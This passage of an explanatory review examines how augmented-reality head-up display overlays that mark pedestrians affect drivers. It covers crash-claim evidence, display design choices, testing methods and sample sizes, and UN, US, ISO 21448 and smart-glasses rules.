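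Studies differ on whether marking a hazard helps or hinders people. Wang, Wu and Chen found that viewers of road videos missed fewer marked pedestrians, Haeuslschmid and colleagues found no change in correct judgements, and Kim found that people did worse with boxes. The tasks and graphics differ enough to explain these conflicting results, so no single value of *m* fits all overlays.

The most important gap in the evidence is how often drivers miss hazards that the overlay leaves unmarked. The miss rate for these hazards rose in Wang, Wu and Chen's video experiment, while Rusch and colleagues found no such harm in a simulator where nobody stepped into the road. None of the experiments measured how often drivers who have had weeks of accurate marks overlook an unmarked pedestrian walking into the car's path.

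None of them measured the overlap between drivers' and detectors' misses either. That would require showing the same pedestrians to a detector and to drivers without an overlay, and comparing which ones each missed. The figures of 28%, 55% and 70% therefore only illustrate that overlap could cancel most of an overlay's benefit.

Even with every value filled in, the formula would omit any harm from needless braking and would count a pedestrian whom the driver notices too late as noticed. It accounts for false alarms only through *m*, which rises when they make drivers slower to believe a correct mark.

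### What insurance claims show

Crash records could avoid these difficulties because they include all of a display's effects. The nearest available evidence comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS partner organisation that compares insurance claims for cars with and without particular features. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years (one is a single car insured for one year). About a fifth of these were for cars with a HUD.

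The cars with a HUD had 2.7% fewer claims for damage to the insured car, with a confidence interval of 1.7% to 3.6%, and 9% fewer claims for injuries to other people. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the HUD may not have caused them. People who pay for a car with a HUD may drive more carefully than others. HLDI adjusted for the model, the place, the driver's age, sex and marital status, and the car's other assistance systems, but could not adjust for how carefully people drive. It also could not tell from the data what kind of crash led to each claim.

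The Mazda display is an ordinary HUD that shows speed, navigation and safety alerts. If text on the windscreen often made drivers overlook brake lights, one might expect more claims from these cars. The lower rate is some reassurance that a HUD is at least no worse overall than the dashboard it partly replaces. That is compatible with de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard's results, because they compared text on a HUD with no text. Claim rates are weak evidence about rare emergencies, which are the subject of NHTSA's *HUD Research Plan*. The plan mainly aims to find out whether HUDs change how well drivers take in the road ahead and respond when a crash is imminent.

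Mazda's Traffic Sign Recognition, a feature on the same cars, is closer to an overlay because it shows drivers what software has recognised. It uses a camera or stored map data to display speed limits and other signs on the HUD. Cars with it had 6% more claims for damage to other people's property, and no significant reduction in any type of claim. Only 3% of the insured vehicle years included the feature, and IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) calls its effects unclear, perhaps because of the small sample. These results give no evidence of a benefit, but they don't establish that the displayed signs caused crashes.

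BMW's Night Vision is closer in purpose, since its thermal camera warns of pedestrians and animals in the dark. The warning appears in the instrument cluster and the camera's picture on a central screen, so drivers have to look away from the road to see either. According to HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021), cars with the Night Vision package had 4.7% fewer claims for damage to the insured car and 17.2% fewer for damage to other people's property. The package includes headlights that turn with the steering, which on their own were associated with reductions of 1.2% and 8.4%.

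Pedestrian warnings probably do not explain the rest. Hitting a pedestrian seldom damages other people's property, so avoiding such crashes could hardly cut property claims by so much. Claims for injuries to other people, which would include pedestrians, were 14.6% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cars with Night Vision made up less than 1% of the insured vehicle years, and their buyers may again have been unusually careful.

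Neither analysis covers AR-HUDs, so they provide no crash evidence on graphics that mark hazards in the driver's view. Even a large set of insurance claims might not show the effect of these graphics, because most claims come from low-speed incidents in car parks, according to IIHS. An overlay could therefore greatly change the number of pedestrians drivers hit without visibly changing the total number of claims.

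## Which design choices make a wrong or distracting overlay less harmful?

An overlay's break-even recall depends on how often drivers miss marked and unmarked hazards, and design affects both. When the detector misses the man between the vans, a designer can still leave the driver more attention to spot him and avoid suggesting that the street is clear.

### Show fewer things at once

Removing graphics reduces clutter and gives drivers more time to look for unmarked hazards. *Effects of Driving Task Demands and Information Load on AR-HUD Cognitive Efficiency* (2026) describes a test of how much an AR-HUD should show. The researchers gave 40 people aged 20 to 27 a memory test and picked the 16 highest and 16 lowest scorers. These 32 watched 15-second videos of a city junction, an expressway and a construction zone, and steered or braked when a cue appeared, though their actions did not control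 the car in the video. The display showed one to six items, starting with a single warning graphic.

At the junction, the 27 people in the final analysis looked at the graphics for about 3 seconds per video when there was one item and for more than 10 seconds when there were three or more. In the construction zone, viewing time rose from less than a second with one item to about 11 seconds with four or more. On the expressway, it stayed at about 6 to 7 seconds. Part of the increase may be a measurement artefact, because more items cover more of the view and a glance at the road behind them can count as a glance at the graphics.

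The researchers recommend showing two or three items to people with low memory scores and four to six to those with high scores, with fewer in demanding scenes. The evidence for separate limits is weak. Memory, scene and number of items interacted in their effect on viewing time but not on reaction time, and pupil size, a sign of mental effort, did not change with the number of items. The analysis also excluded wrong responses and those slower than 3 seconds, which could have been the clearest signs of overload.

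Showing every driver two or three items is a reasonable default, because extra items took up viewing time without reliably speeding up responses. The researchers advise showing less in real driving, where people also have to steer. The drawback is that drivers must do without some information or look down for it. Removing unnecessary text probably helps more than shortening it, since even one-line messages caused drivers in de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard's study to miss more.

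### Leave obvious objects unmarked

Designers can also reduce clutter by marking only some road users. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, studied which ones are worth marking. In their experiment, 20 people supervised a simulated level 2 car that steered and braked automatically. At some junctions, boxes appeared around pedestrians and vehicles that could cross the car's path. A second later, the researchers froze the scene, hid all the road users and asked participants where the road users had been.

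In light traffic, with about five road users at each junction, boxes helped people notice a pedestrian crossing on the far side and a car at the far right. In dense traffic, with about ten, boxes made people worse at locating cars in the centre of the view. Gao and colleagues suggest that these cars were already obvious, so marking them only added to the workload. Across all objects, people gave correct answers 60% of the time with boxes and 52% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had 20 participants and made many comparisons, so some of the results for individual objects may also be due to chance.

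These participants sat in a stationary car with little to do but watch, so a manual driver might be overloaded by fewer boxes. If the pattern holds, an overlay should mark pedestrians who are easy to overlook and not the car straight ahead. But the people a driver overlooks are often the ones the detector misses. Selective marking also makes an unmarked object ambiguous, because it could be harmless, obvious or undetected. Drivers might learn that the boxes don't mark everything, or they might assume that anyone hard to see will have one.

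Some graphics don't depend on detecting people, so a missed pedestrian does not affect them. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* (Ma, Li and Zuo, 2024) describes work by Tönnis and colleagues in which a bar on the road showed where the car would stop if the driver braked. The bar performed better overall than the other designs and reduced workload. Its position depends on the car's speed and the road's grip, so a wrong estimate of grip puts it in the wrong place. At 50 km/h, a bar set for the dry road in the earlier stopping-distance example would appear about 10 metres too close to the car on the wet road.

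### Use thin, steady marks

An outline hides less of a pedestrian than a filled shape does, but the support for this advantage comes more from geometry than from driving experiments. Filled shapes have some support from research on automated driving. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which colouring in whole objects improved people's awareness without changing their trust or mental load. Hiding a pedestrian's face matters little to a passenger, but a manual driver may need to see where the pedestrian is looking.

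Stronger marks can also draw attention away from the road. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyraud and colleagues that used a simulated AR display. Drivers looked more at general cues, and less at the road, when the cues were brighter or larger. Subtle cues suited to the drivers' task helped them focus on relevant hazards.

Flashing is meant to help a driver who would otherwise miss a correct warning. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Effect of AR-HUD Warning Information Presentation Modes on Driver Situation Awareness*. Twelve students watched videos of automated driving and braked when a hazard appeared, while listening to music or answering questions of varying difficulty. The warning flashed for a quarter, half or three quarters of each two-second cycle. The table shows average reaction times.

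| Warning | Low distraction | Medium distraction | High distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flashing | 0.90 s | 1.22 s | 2.78 s |
| Flashing for 25% of the cycle | 0.83 s | 0.99 s | 1.99 s |
| Flashing for 50% of the cycle | 0.78 s | 0.95 s | 1.39 s |
| Flashing for 75% of the cycle | 0.79 s | 1.10 s | 1.51 s |

Shen and colleagues recommend the 50% setting. However, they define "no flashing" as a warning that neither flashes nor stays constant, so it is unclear whether they compared flashing with a steady mark or with no visible mark. Each video also had a different hazard, which may explain some of the differences. In the low-distraction condition, which is closest to a manual driver watching the road, the 50% setting saved 0.12 seconds, or about 1.6 metres at 50 km/h.

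Flashing also has drawbacks. Students answered 59% of questions about the scene correctly with the 75% setting, compared with 69% without flashing and 71% with the 50% setting. On the road, a flashing false alarm would probably be harder to ignore than a steady one, and drivers could confuse flashing with a box that flickers because the detector keeps losing the object. Designers could therefore make marks flash only when a collision is close and the detection is reliable.

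### Point to a side when the position is uncertain

A tight box is useful only if it lands on the right person. Someone 0.8 metres wide spans 2.3° at a distance of 20 metres. A mark that may be 3° off in either direction, as in the earlier example of a turning car, has to be about 8° wide to be sure of including them. It would then take up most of a typical AR-HUD's 10° field of view and could hide other people. A cue at the edge of the windscreen can indicate the person's general direction without covering anyone.

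In *Evaluation of Interfaces for Augmenting a Driver's Ability to Anticipate Front Risks*, Krüger, Krüger and Mukai tested such a cue in manual driving on real roads. They fitted a strip of lights along the base of the windscreen. Dots of light moved outwards from the direction of the hazard. As the risk rose, the dots sped up and changed from white to yellow to red. Six experienced drivers with advanced training used the car for their daily trips. They drove for at least three days with each type of display and three with only an ordinary collision warning.

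The strip had no measurable effect on safety, but these drivers had little room to improve. The lights came on when the estimated time to closest approach fell below 7 seconds, and the lowest estimate in each encounter averaged between 5.6 and 6.1 seconds in every condition. Drivers reported noticing the strip even while looking at the navigation screen. They also said it seemed urgent too early and drew too much attention, so a broad cue can still be distracting.

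Better evidence comes from Wolfe and colleagues' study of dashboard-camera clips. A bar that didn't show where the hazard was saved about as much time as a correctly placed ring, and it couldn't draw anyone's attention to the wrong side. But every bar coincided with a real hazard, so the study didn't test false alarms, and Song and Wolfe found that beeps stopped helping when some were false. A cue that gives a direction can give the wrong one, and the driver still has to find the hazard.

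### Make doubt visible

A display could draw doubtful detections with a faint or dashed outline instead of hiding them. For YOLOv12-X in the earlier table, outlining detections with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 this way would mark almost nine more pedestrians in every 100. It would also add false alarms, though a driver may be less likely to brake for a faint or dashed outline than for a solid one.

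Krüger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which alerts that grew stronger with the system's confidence improved drivers' responses and trust. Their own displays varied with collision risk, which is different from the chance that a detection is correct. A driver who sees a faint box needs to know whether it means that the pedestrian is far away or that the detection may be false.

Most tests of uncertainty displays involve automated cars, and their results differ. Colley and colleagues report that Beller and colleagues found that a simple symbol with human features increased awareness and trust. When Helldin and colleagues showed uncertainty as abstract bars, people trusted the automation less but took control sooner. Less trust is a good result if the automation is unreliable.

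Those displays helped people decide whether to take over from the car. A manual driver is already in control and needs to know which part of the street to search, so a general confidence symbol would help little. Colley and colleagues also note that abstract symbols may hide the source of the uncertainty. A dashed box around the doubtful object would show the source, but the driver might have only a moment to interpret it while steering.

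Each way of showing that a detection is uncertain has a drawback. *Uncertain Pointer* (2026), a study of selecting objects by pointing at them in AR, explores size and colour as signs of confidence. But a larger box covers more of the road, and drivers may read a change of colour as a change in urgency. A HUD cannot blur an object to show that its detection is uncertain.

Fading works poorly in daylight. Suppose a full-strength mark has a contrast ratio of 1.5 against the road. At 30% brightness, its ratio falls to 1.15, the minimum that Gish and Staplin suggest, so a fainter mark might be invisible. Dashes can stay at full brightness, so they are better in principle, although a small dashed box could look solid at a distance.

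Any display style can show doubt only about something the detector has reported, so a pedestrian it misses gets no dashed box. The confidence scores also have to match how often the detections are correct. If only 70% of the marks with a score of 0.9 are correct, a solid outline will give drivers too much confidence in them.

### Switch off visibly when the detector degrades

In heavy rain or glare, a detector may miss so many people that the overlay does more harm than good. If the boxes simply stop appearing, the display looks the same as it would on an empty street. If a few correct boxes remain, the system may appear to be working normally.

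The closest experiment again concerns automated driving. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise a simulated level 2 car that failed to respond to six hazards and gave no warning. Each group saw either no overlay, boxes around everything the car had detected, the car's planned path, or both boxes and path. During a failure, the boxes left out the hazard and the planned path ran into it.

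Boxes alone raised participants' ratings of their own awareness. The planned path, with or without boxes, raised their trust even though the car was failing. Overall, the type of overlay had no significant effect on whether people took over in time. An exploratory analysis suggests that boxes may help indirectly by raising awareness, but people who saw both boxes and the path rated their awareness lower than people who saw only boxes.

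Participants had also practised with a silent failure, so they had reason to be suspicious of a missing box. Drivers without that practice may be less likely to see a missing box as a sign of failure. In manual driving, the car also has no planned path that could reveal the error by running towards the pedestrian.

A safer design would remove all the hazard marks when the detector becomes unreliable and show a steady message, such as "pedestrian marking off", in a fixed place. Wang and colleagues did not test such a message, so the case for it rests on the argument that drivers could otherwise mistake an empty display for a road without hazards. The message should appear early, since a driver who relies on the marks may need time to start searching normally again.

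Deciding when to switch the marks off is difficult because software can't measure its recall during a drive. A missed person leaves no record, so the software has to use indirect signs, such as heavy rain, a dirty lens, an overexposed picture or disagreement between the camera and another sensor. A cautious limit would often remove the marks at night and in bad weather, when drivers most need help, but a looser one would keep unreliable marks on the display. The system should restore the marks only after a sustained improvement, so that they don't keep switching on and off when conditions hover around the limit.

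### Restore the full view when risk rises

Effects that blur or hide things need a stricter rule. Li and colleagues found no reliable benefit from blur in their virtual city. They propose, but have not tested, reducing or disabling it when risk rises, when something critical to safety enters the scene or when the driver shows signs of discomfort. They argue that ratings collected after a drive can favour settings that feel fine in routine traffic but are unsuitable in an emergency.

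Its weakness is that the system has to recognise the danger first. If the detector misses a blurred child, the child's approach won't turn off the blur. The system could also use signs that don't depend on recognising anyone, such as a nearby junction on the map, rain or the driver touching the brake. Braking is a late sign, though, because the driver has usually already seen a reason to slow down. Billboards that suddenly become sharp again could also distract the driver just as the hazard appears, so it would be better to restore the full view well before a junction than during an emergency.

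Drivers also need a way to turn the graphics off in one step, ideally with a button on the steering wheel, so they can remove a persistent false mark or an arrow that covers the road without searching through a menu. A single button is also safer than a long list of settings, since Colley and colleagues warn that people who customise a display can create overlapping or low-contrast graphics. However, annoyed drivers may leave useful warnings off. The button is also too slow for emergencies. If finding and pressing it takes two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

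An off button is least useful when the driver doesn't know that something is hidden. Participants in the second blur study rated the blur's visibility at 5.9 out of 7 on average, but some barely noticed it during the memory task. One said, "I almost did not notice whether it was blurred." A driver who is that distracted is even less likely to notice that one cyclist is missing. A permanent symbol could show that an effect is on, but not what it is hiding.

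## How are overlays tested and regulated?

Most standard tests of in-car displays date from when displays sat in the dashboard and drivers visibly looked away from the road to use them. Gabbard and colleagues point out that the common methods rely on data from early-2000s vehicles, and they cite research suggesting that these methods are of limited use for testing AR-HUDs.

### What the usual tests measure

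A glance test measures how long drivers look away from the road while using a display. The best-known limits are in NHTSA's 2013 distraction guidelines. At least 21 of 24 drivers must average no more than 2 seconds per glance away from the road, exceed 2 seconds in no more than 15% of those glances, and look away for no more than 12 seconds in total.

Whether a HUD passes the test depends on what counts as looking away. A three-line message on the Virginia test road took 7.3 seconds to read. The message passes if researchers treat the windscreen as part of the road scene, because the driver never looked away, but if they treat the text as a display, reading it in a single unbroken look exceeds the 2-second limit. When the text overlaps the car ahead, as it did in Virginia, an eye tracker cannot show which of the two the driver is looking at.

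If looking at the windscreen counts as looking at the road, a HUD can seem like an improvement regardless of what the driver is attending to. Gabbard and colleagues describe a road study by Wiesner and colleagues in which drivers with an AR-HUD kept their eyes towards the road for longer and took shorter glances at the instruments, but their glances at the HUD were slightly longer than those at a display lower down. Goodge came to doubt eyes-on-road time as a measure of attention for the same reason, though in tests of automated driving.

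Lane-keeping tests measure how far the car drifts. They can detect when a display takes a driver's eyes and hands away from steering, but they may miss the effect of a display that drivers only read, because drivers can hold a lane with peripheral vision while reading, as they did in Virginia.

The detection response task, defined in the standard ISO 17488, measures mental load more directly. In the procedure De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard describe, the driver sees a light, feels a vibration or hears a sound at random intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, and presses a small switch as fast as possible. Slow or missing responses suggest that the display is taking up attention. One version puts red lights 11° to 23° to the side, on the theory that a heavy workload narrows the field in which people notice things. Another uses a single, brighter light straight ahead.

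A ten-minute test with one signal every 4 seconds contains 150 signals. The driver knows what they look like, roughly where they will appear, and that the next one will come soon. Inattentional blindness is most likely when people don't expect the thing they miss, so a display could cause it and still pass this test. The lights also stay the same size and in the same position relative to the driver, whereas a pedestrian appears larger and moves outwards in the driver's view as the car approaches.

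The task is even worse at detecting reliance on the overlay. Drivers don't expect the overlay to mark the test light, so a driver who has stopped searching unmarked pavements could still press the switch every time. A slow response is good evidence that a display demands too much, but a fast one does little to show that the driver would notice the man between the vans.

### Objects that belong on a road

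De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard replaced the artificial signals with a brake light, a child mannequin and a small wooden target. The target comes from road-lighting research, where engineers use it to judge how well drivers can see. It should be easy to see in daylight, so a driver who misses it has probably been distracted. Each driver went through 40 events, 16 of which had nothing to detect, so drivers could not expect something every time.

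The method then combines each missed or late response with the driver's gaze.

| Driver's eyes | No response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| On the object for at least 0.1 seconds | Inattentional blindness | Attention capture, noticed where the driver was looking |
| Not on the object | Failure to look | Attention capture, noticed in peripheral vision |

A driver in the top row would pass a glance test. A detection task without eye tracking would show that the driver missed the brake light, but not whether the driver had looked at it. The remedy depends on that difference, because moving a message closer to the line of sight might help someone who never looked at the brake light, but probably not someone who looked straight at it.

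The method is expensive because it needs a closed road, a second car and driver, and eye-tracking glasses. The experimenter in the back seat was too busy to time responses accurately, so two researchers re-timed them from video. The method has also not yet been used to test marks on hazards, because the display showed only text. Researchers could use the same road to measure how much drivers rely on the marks, by marking most of the mannequins and leaving a few unmarked.

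Even then, the drivers would not be surprised, because they would know what to look for.

### One surprise per driver

Researchers can truly surprise a driver only about once. After a mannequin has rolled out from behind a van, the driver will watch every van for the rest of the session. In Long's flight simulator experiment, the surprise was an airliner on the runway, and it appeared only on the last of 36 approaches, which gave one result per pilot. For the same reason, researchers need two separate groups of drivers to compare reactions to a surprise with and without the overlay.

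This makes the experiments large. Suppose that drivers miss a share *p*₁ of surprises without an overlay and *p*₂ with one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

drivers. For miss rates of 10% and 20%, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 drivers in each group.

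| Missed without overlay | Missed with overlay | Drivers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Experiments on overlays typically have about 24 drivers per group. If an overlay doubled the miss rate from 10% to 20%, an experiment of that size would usually find "no significant difference" and would detect the increase only about one time in six.

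Some drivers will also give unusable results. Long had to leave out seven of 32 pilots. At that rate, a researcher would have to recruit about 256 drivers per group to keep 200.

Studies that measure reaction times need fewer people than those that record a yes or no, because reaction times carry more information. If an overlay slows responses by half a standard deviation, about 63 drivers per group are enough to detect the effect. But a driver who never notices the pedestrian has no reaction time, and an analysis that leaves those drivers out omits the worst failures. Online videos make large samples affordable, but the participants aren't steering.

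### Testing the picture itself

ISO/TS 21957, a technical specification for head-up displays (ISO, 2023), sets out how laboratories can measure the image without involving drivers. The measurements include the image's distance, field of view, brightness, contrast and distortion, as well as ghost images, which are faint second copies of a graphic.

These tests are relevant to how much a graphic hides and how well the driver can see it. A distortion test can also reveal registration error caused by the optics, but not error caused by a late or mistaken detection, because a sharp box can still surround the wrong object, such as a postbox.

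### UN rules for graphics on the windscreen

The most specific rules come from a United Nations forum that writes common technical regulations for vehicles. Authorities in participating countries use these regulations to approve a vehicle type before sale. One of them, UN Regulation No. 125, protects the driver's forward view. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R125* (2021) records an amendment, in force since 22 June 2022, that added provisions on "field of vision assistants", the UN's term for systems that show information in that view.

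Japan's transport ministry summarised the new provisions in MLIT's *視界アシスタント（FVA）情報に関する要件について（UN-R125）* (2022). Because graphics can block the view, a display may show only information related to driving, which includes:

- warnings of dangerous traffic situations, such as an oncoming car during a turn
- warnings about pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users
- help with keeping a safe distance, changing lanes or following a new speed limit
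- navigation and alerts about features such as pedestrian crossings

Drivers must be able to adjust the brightness and switch the display off easily. Information unrelated to driving is allowed before the driver takes the car out of park and releases the brake. It is also allowed in a certain area at the bottom of the windscreen, apparently even while the car is moving. A song title could therefore be legal there, although text on a HUD made drivers in Virginia miss more.

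According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Field of Vision Assistant* (2024), experts from Finland, France, Germany and Sweden supported a cautious approach to information unrelated to driving when the UN moved these provisions into a separate regulation. Specialists in display design shared their concern about distraction. The new regulation, UN Regulation No. 176, came into force on 23 June 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It replaces the display provisions of No. 125 for cars and vans and also covers buses and lorries. It excludes motorcycles because the working group wanted experience with ordinary vehicles first.

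According to the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the regulation aims to make sure that the system helps the driver while limiting obstruction and possible distraction. A display that often misses pedestrians arguably fails to help, but this general aim sets no maximum miss rate for a test laboratory to check. MLIT's summary of the earlier provisions likewise covers what a display may show and how the driver controls it, but includes no limit on missing or false marks. It expressly allows pedestrian warnings, so a display may draw a box around the woman at the kerb, but the carmaker decides whether the man between the vans gets one too.

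A proposed supplement would specify when the rules apply to cars that can also drive themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R176*, the display would have to comply whenever a person drives from the driver's seat, but not while the car is parked or driving itself. The display could then show films or large graphics in automated mode, but would have to clear them before the person takes over.

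### Cameras that watch the driver

In 2026 the same UN forum adopted Regulation No. 183, on systems that warn distracted drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) describes their task as detecting when a driver's visual focus has been away from driving for too long. This should help with phones and dashboard screens, but a driver reading a message on the windscreen faces forwards, so the camera may not detect the distraction.

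Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has the same difficulty. Its 2026 scheme gives more credit to systems that track the driver's eyes and head, and rewards physical controls for functions such as indicators and wipers. It also tests whether cars brake for pedestrians. These tests can improve the systems that back up an overlay, but a car can pass every braking test even if its overlay draws boxes late, in the wrong place or not at all.

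### The United States and China

UN Regulation No. 176 does not bind carmakers in the United States or Chinese markets, because neither country has joined the 1958 agreement behind it. This matters especially for China, which S&P Global Mobility expects to make most of the world's AR-HUDs.

NHTSA's distraction guidelines are voluntary and mainly cover tasks unrelated to controlling the car safely. They recommend that carmakers disable some of these tasks, including reading text messages, while the car is moving. A carmaker that follows them would not show the messages used in Virginia. A box around a pedestrian is meant for safety, so it falls outside the guidelines' main focus, and they set no standard for whether it is correct.

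The federal standard for vehicle glass, FMVSS 205, requires the windows a driver needs to see through to let in at least 70% of light. This limits how dark a windscreen can be, including one with a display film or coating. The standard does not limit the light that a projector adds, although at night a bright graphic can hide far more than slightly darker glass can.

### A missed pedestrian under ISO 21448

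ISO 21448 is the standard that comes closest to addressing detector errors. It covers danger from systems that work as designed but not well enough, while a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken camera. Suppose a detector misses a man in a dark coat because his confidence score fell below the threshold. This is the kind of error ISO 21448 covers, since the camera and software had no fault.

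An engineer applying the standard would first describe the weakness, which is poor recall for partly hidden people at dusk. The engineer would then list the conditions that trigger it, such as dark clothing and parked vans, and work out what could happen to the man. If the risk is too high, the engineer might add a thermal camera, lower the threshold or switch the marks off in poor light, and then test again.

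The standard also requires a search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet. For example, two cars in the IIHS tests failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which a carmaker could easily have assumed would make a pedestrian easier to detect.

The hardest step for an overlay is deciding whether the driver can prevent the harm. If drivers still search as carefully as they did before, a carmaker could fairly argue that a missing box leaves them no worse off than having no overlay, because the man is visible through the windscreen and the driver is responsible for seeing him. The argument fails if drivers have come to rely on the boxes. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, which should include this reliance.

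For the assessment, an engineer would therefore have to estimate how often drivers who are used to the overlay miss hazards it hasn't marked. Using the miss rate for drivers without an overlay would lead the engineer to conclude that a missing box adds no risk.

The standard sets no minimum recall and leaves the manufacturer to justify what level of risk is acceptable. It is aimed especially at emergency braking and automated driving. A carmaker might examine a display less strictly because it only informs the driver, but in manual driving that information can determine where the driver looks.

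### Smart glasses at the wheel

UN Regulation No. 176 concerns the approval of vehicles, so it does not cover glasses that a driver brings along. Such glasses are now ordinary consumer products. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, for example, went on sale in the United States in September 2025 and shows messages and directions in one lens.

Germany has the clearest rule. Since 2017, its road traffic regulations have prohibited drivers from using a visual display worn on the head. The ban applies to the type of device, whatever it shows, so drivers may not use AR glasses even for perfectly accurate pedestrian markers.

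In Britain and California, the rules depend more on what the screen shows. British regulations forbid driving with a screen in view unless it shows information about the vehicle, its location or the route, or helps the driver see the road next to the vehicle. Britain's phone ban applies to handheld devices, so it does not cover glasses, but police can still charge a distracted driver with careless driving. California prohibits video screens that show entertainment or business applications where the driver can see them, with exceptions for navigation and for displays that supplement the driver's view of the road. A text message in a lens would be hard to defend under either law. A box around a pedestrian would be easier to defend, and neither law sets a requirement for how often the box must be correct.

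In October 2013 a police officer near San Diego stopped Cecilia Abadie for speeding and also cited her under the Californian rule for wearing Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses with a small display above one eye. A traffic court dismissed the Google Glass charge in January 2014 because there was no proof that the display had been on. Proving this is still a problem with newer smart glasses, which look more like ordinary glasses. Drivers who need prescription lenses also have a reason to keep them on when the display is off.
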